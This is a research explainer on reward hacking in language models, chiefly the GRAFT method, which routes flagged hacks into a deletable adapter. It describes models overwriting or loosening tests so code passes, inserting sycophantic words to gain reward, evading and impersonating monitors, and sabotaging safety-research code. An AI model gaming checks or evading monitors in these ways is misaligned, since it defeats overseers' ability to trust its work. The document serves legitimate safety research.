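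The biggest difference may be that models relearn dispositions more easily than knowledge. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens to recover its biology knowledge, while about 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make an ordinary model broadly misaligned. So even if developers removed a disposition completely, a short round of bad training could create it again. Removing knowledge also doesn't remove a disposition, so a model without its virology module may still be willing to help with a weapon but know too little to do so. Researchers would need to test separately whether routing can also contain a disposition, for example by applying it to reward hacking.

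## Reward hacking confined to a removable adapter

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes two environments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to hack. In one, it could overwrite the tests meant to check its code, and in the other, it earned part of its reward by being sycophantic in conversations about medicine.

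Learning to reward hack can also lead to other misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage code used in safety research, a case of emergent misalignment.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether gradient routing can confine reward hacking to an adapter that developers delete after training. The method is called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning).

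### Why a penalty can teach the hacks it misses

Developers can use a monitor, such as a keyword detector or a second language model, to flag attempts that look like hacks. They can then subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged attempts, but this works badly when the monitor recognises only some hacks.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time and earns 1 when it does, while two different hacks always earn 1. The monitor detects only the first hack. A penalty of 2 lowers the reward for that hack to −1, below the honest average of 0.6, but the second hack still earns 1, so training moves the model to the second hack. Neither a larger penalty nor discarding flagged attempts would prevent this, because the monitor never flags the second hack.

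*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also warns that training against a monitor could lead to evasive behaviour. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary of the GRAFT work, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) add that a monitor may be useful early in training but later fail to detect hacks. They cite models that learned hacks too subtle for a language-model judge, or that impersonated the judge.

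### Two adapters and three kinds of update

GRAFT leaves the reward as it is and uses the monitor only to decide which weights an attempt may change. Ward and colleagues add two adapters to a finished model, each consisting of extra units in every MLP layer. The output of a layer's MLP becomes

$$\text{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x),$$

where $g_R$ is the "retain" adapter, which stays in the model, and $g_F$ is the "forget" adapter, which they delete after training. The original weights stay fixed, and both adapters start with an output of zero. In a model with 8 billion weights, the two adapters together add only about 0.7 per cent.

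| Attempt | Adapters active | Adapters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | Both | Both |
| Main task, flagged | Both | Forget adapter only, with a doubled gradient |
| Anchor task | Retain adapter only | Retain adapter only |

The anchor task is a similar task, ideally one without a loophole. It trains the model in the form developers will eventually use, without the forget adapter.

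The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty on the hacks it flags. A flagged attempt changes only one adapter, while an unflagged attempt changes two, so without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks about half as strongly as unflagged ones.

Ward and colleagues also adjust how training compares attempts. In the standard method, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and training reinforces those with above-average reward. GRAFT compares each attempt with the average of the unflagged ones instead:

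$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of unflagged attempts}}{\text{standard deviation of all rewards}}.$$

Suppose that, in four attempts at one prompt, two flagged hacks and one honest solution each earn a reward of 1, and an honest failure earns 0. The average reward is 0.75, so the honest solution is 0.25 above average and the failure is 0.75 below. The retain adapter learns only from these two unflagged attempts, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. If the baseline is instead the average of the unflagged attempts, 0.5, the solution is 0.5 above it and the failure is 0.5 below, so the two balance.

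The type of adapter matters here, although it made little difference in GRAM. Ward and colleagues found that low-rank adapters separated the behaviours less well than extra units did. Two low-rank adapters on the same matrix add up to a single change in that matrix. In the extreme case where each could represent any change, every unflagged attempt would give both the same gradient, so nothing would make them diverge.

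### An arithmetic task with an editable test

The main experiment uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and a number puzzle. For example, the model might have to make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once, which it can do by adding them. The prompt contains two short pieces of code, one with a blank for the answer and one that tests the answer. The model has to return both, and it earns full reward if its answer passes the test it returned.

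The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each number appears once, or changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor catches every always-passing test and nothing else. Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples so that it would discover the hacks more consistently. After this fine-tuning, it hacked on 4.7 per cent of attempts. The anchor task was a set of programming problems from LeetCode, a website for coding practice.

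| Training | Attempts that hack afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no intervention | Most |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | About 26%, by removing the check on the numbers |
| Two adapters, no routing, one adapter deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38%, by replacing the test |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

With the penalty, whatever its size, the model stopped replacing the test and instead learned to remove the check on the numbers, as predicted. Developers who relied on this monitor might conclude that the model did not hack. Ward and colleagues ranked the models trained without GRAFT, using only the information these developers would have. The top-ranked model had been trained with the penalty and hacked on 28 per cent of attempts.

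The row without routing is a control in which both adapters learned from every attempt. Deleting one adapter still left a hacking rate of about 22 per cent. The low rate under GRAFT must therefore come largely from the routing, not just from the anchor task or from removing half of the new weights.

GRAFT also improved the model's honest performance. On a version of the puzzle where hacking is impossible, the model solved more puzzles after the adapter was deleted than the starting model did. The main text puts the gap at about 16 percentage points, while an appendix gives solve rates of 79.2 and 60.2 per cent, a gap of 19 points. By either figure, GRAFT matched the best alternatives. Training only on the anchor task did not teach the model to hack, but it improved the puzzle score only slightly.

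Inoculation prompting, a competing method, instructs or permits the model to hack during training and removes the instruction afterwards. This is meant to make the model associate hacking with the instruction. In the main experiment, inoculation prompting left more hacking than GRAFT and solved fewer puzzles. But when only half of the prompts allowed hacking, which may be closer to ordinary training, it did as well as GRAFT on both measures. It also needs no monitor during training.

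This experiment provides little evidence on whether deletion removes hacks that the monitor can't see. Under GRAFT, the model learned to replace the test, which was always rewarded, and it never started using the other hacks, so there were none to remove. That is still a useful outcome, because the penalty led the model to use them.

Tests on other coding tasks give more direct evidence. On a LeetCode environment with an editable test, the starting model hacked on 11.5 per cent of attempts. With both adapters active, the trained model hacked on 39.6 per cent, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, which was not possible in the number puzzle. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9 per cent. The forget adapter had therefore come to produce a form of hacking that nobody had labelled. However, the anchor task had also trained the retain adapter on honest LeetCode solutions,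 which may have helped lower the rate. The extra hacking also depended on prompts that resembled the training format. In four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the model with both adapters hacked little more than the starting model.

### Saying that a banana is "indeed" yellow

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six toy environments where the monitor has a blind spot. In one of them, the model answers simple questions about objects. On questions about colour, it earns an extra 0.1 reward for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" it uses, up to 0.3. The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". The last column shows the reward after this environment's penalty of 10.

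| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Correct answer | Extra word | Total | Flagged | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 |

With the penalty, "indeed yellow" earns the most reward of these answers, and the penalised model learned to use "indeed" all the time. Under GRAFT, "actually" and "indeed" earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the word that the monitor misses. If the model uses both, the "actually" answers change only the forget adapter, but the "indeed" answers change both adapters, so the retain adapter could learn to use "indeed".

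In all six environments, both flagged and unflagged hacks were rare after the adapter was deleted, and the models performed better on the real task than before training. Penalties and filtering left high rates of hacking, almost all of it in forms the monitor missed. Even when Ward and colleagues made the monitor overlook nine in ten of the hacks it could recognise, GRAFT produced less hacking than a penalty did, though often with worse task performance.

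These runs still used some penalties. Such a small model learned little from a different anchor task, so the anchor was the same environment with only the retain adapter active and a penalty of 2 on flagged attempts. This setup applied to 128 of every 640 attempts. Another version used anchor prompts where hacking was impossible, so no penalty was needed. The models again showed no hacking after deletion, but some of their improvement on the task may have come from the anchor prompts.

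The result can also depend on which hacks the monitor catches. In an environment about adding numbers, the monitor flagged "indeed" and missed answers that used only the other three words. When Ward and colleagues reversed this, the model hacked at a rate of about 60 per cent even after they deleted the forget adapter. This is the clearest case of the adapter failing to cover what the monitor missed. The same reversal did not have this effect in two other environments, which they attribute to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks there.

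### A larger model that learns from recorded attempts

The largest experiment trains Qwen3-32B with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed collection of attempts instead of making its own. More capable models produced these multi-step attempts on Terminal Wrench, a set of 331 programming tasks with flaws in their grading. Half of the attempts in the training data were hacks. Ward and colleagues labelled a random fifth of the hacks and left everything else unlabelled, so about 44 per cent of the unlabelled attempts were hacks.

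The trained models were tested on 99 held-out tasks. In one test, an added prompt told the model to look for ways to pass the checks without doing the work.

| Training | Tasks hacked when the prompt invited it |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Only honest attempts (perfect filtering) | About 30% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0 |

GRAFT also matched perfect filtering's rate of correct solutions. Ward and colleagues read the attempts and found that the model always tried to solve the task honestly. However, the model made only one attempt at each of 99 tasks, so finding no reward hacking is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

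GRAFT hacked much less than a model trained with perfect filtering, which never saw a hack. This is odd for a method meant only to contain hacking, because such a model is the natural target. The retain adapter may have learned to resist hacking, rather than just failing to learn it. During training, the forget adapter makes hacks more likely, and the honest attempts in the unlabelled data would train the retain adapter to counteract this. That resistance would remain after the forget adapter is removed. No experiment has tested this explanation. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring a prompt that asks for hacks may not be desirable, and they present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

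Without the prompt, the benefit is unclear. All the methods hacked on fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks, except ordinary training and a filter that removed only the labelled hacks. The version without routing also hacked rarely and solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT. Ward and colleagues trained each model only once, and with 99 tasks the margins of error are large, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

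### Why unflagged hacks might not reach the retain adapter

Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why the retain adapter may not learn unflagged hacks, even though these hacks earn full reward and can change both adapters.

The model may never try hacks that the monitor doesn't flag. If a flagged hack already earns full reward, the model gains little by finding another. This explains why unflagged hacks did not emerge in the number puzzle. It can't explain the Qwen3-32B experiment, where the training data were fixed in advance, or the toy environments where the model used unflagged hacks throughout training.

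Unflagged hacks may also produce smaller updates, an effect called inoculation. When training reinforces a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$. Suppose the forget adapter has learned from flagged hacks and raised the probability of a token in an unflagged hack from 0.1 to 0.9. Then $1 - p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so both adapters learn much less from that token.

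The remaining proposal is absorption, in which the forget adapter would take up most of what the model learns from unflagged hacks. Absorption concerns how an update is split between the two adapters, whereas inoculation concerns the update's size.

Ward and colleagues have limited evidence for either inoculation or absorption. To test inoculation, they trained a forget adapter on the labelled hacks, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on the rest of the data. GRAFT did better than this method on Qwen3-32B, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the whole explanation. They call their evidence for absorption weak. Exploratory runs in the toy environments showed no strong difference in gradient size between the adapters, whereas Shilov and colleagues did find one in their experiment with Spanish stories.

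When GRAFT should work depends on which of these explanations is correct. If unflagged hacks stay out of the retain adapter only because the model never produces them, GRAFT offers little protection when the training data already contain them. If inoculation or absorption keeps them out, the unflagged hacks must resemble the flagged ones closely enough for the forget adapter to respond to both.

### Lost skills, missing honest attempts and scarce anchors

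Ward and colleagues report that GRAFT often performs worse on the intended task than a penalty does. Unflagged attempts, including honest solutions, train both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the task may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is deleted. There is some sign of this in the tests on other coding tasks, where deleting the forget adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points in the four variants where the extra hacking didn't appear.

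The model may also stop making honest attempts altogether. In one version of a toy number-sorting task, the model could earn reward on some prompts by copying the list unsorted. It did not learn to recognise the prompts where copying earned nothing, so it copied every time. Since it never sorted a list, there was no sorting to reinforce. A penalty on flagged copies did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile on more prompts. GRAFT avoids teaching evasion by leaving the reward unchanged, but this also leaves the incentive to hack in place.

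A good anchor task may be hard to find, because developers need to know that it has no loophole. The anchor made little difference in the number puzzle, where the solve rate was 79.2 per cent with it and 77.8 per cent without it, and hacking was no higher without it. In two of the toy environments, performance without an anchor fell almost to zero, and in another it fell below that of the starting model. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check thoroughly, but their results show that an imperfect anchor can be good enough. The anchor for Qwen3-32B was a random 1 per cent of the unlabelled data, including hacks.

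The monitors were also simpler than those developers would probably use, because they followed fixed rules and had blind spots that Ward and colleagues designed. A language model acting as a monitor can make less predictable mistakes, such as flagging honest work, and that work would then train only the adapter due for deletion. Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties produce evasion, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice.

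No independent replication appears to exist yet. Cloud, who introduced gradient routing, also co-wrote the GRAFT paper. A concurrent informal experiment with Qwen3-4B tried to do without labelled attempts by starting one of two adapters in a direction associated with hacking. The hacking rate was 53 per cent with that adapter and about 20 per cent without it. But starting the adapters the opposite way round gave about 22 per cent, and the test had only 32 prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence that the starting direction mattered.

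A later method from the company Goodfire goes back to changing the reward. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that it penalises cheating during training by using probes, small models that detect concepts in a network's activity. The method does not test GRAFT, and it raises the question of whether a model could learn to cheat in ways the probes miss.

### Results on the four tests

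| Test | Number puzzle, 8 billion weights | Toy tasks, 135 million weights | Coding tasks, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | From as much as 38% to 1.6% | Almost complete | 0 of 99 when invited to hack; unclear otherwise |
| Damage | Little on similar tasks, 3 to 7 points under some other prompts | Often worse on the task than with a penalty | Correct solutions match perfect filtering when invited to hack |
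| Unlabelled forms | Did not arise on the puzzle; one removed on another task | Removed, but about 60% remained in a reversed test | Removed when invited to hack, with labels missing at random |
| Persistence | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The experiment with Qwen3-32B, where labels were missing at random, was an easier test than the toy environments, where the monitor missed a particular form of hack every time. But the toy models are tiny, and their hacks are as simple as adding a word. None of the experiments tested whether deleting the adapter also prevents the sabotage and deception that can follow from learning to hack.

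The original weights never change, so deleting the forget adapter removes everything it learned, and any hacking learned in training that remains must be in the retain adapter. This is a stronger starting point than in *BLOCK-EM*, where training could change any layer up to the blocked one and misalignment gradually returned. But deleting the adapter doesn't prevent the model from learning to hack again. In the number puzzle, the starting model went from hacking on 4.7 per cent of attempts to hacking on most of them within 200 training steps, and a model trained with GRAFT might do the same if trained on that task without routing.

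A test of persistence could compare the GRAFT model with a model trained only on the anchor task, which never learned the hacks. Both would continue training on the puzzle with the loophole open and no forget adapter, to see whether the GRAFT model starts hacking sooner. Training both on tasks without a loophole would show whether hacking can return when nothing rewards it. Qwen3-32B refused to hack when invited, but that doesn't answer either question, because a prompt doesn't change any weights.
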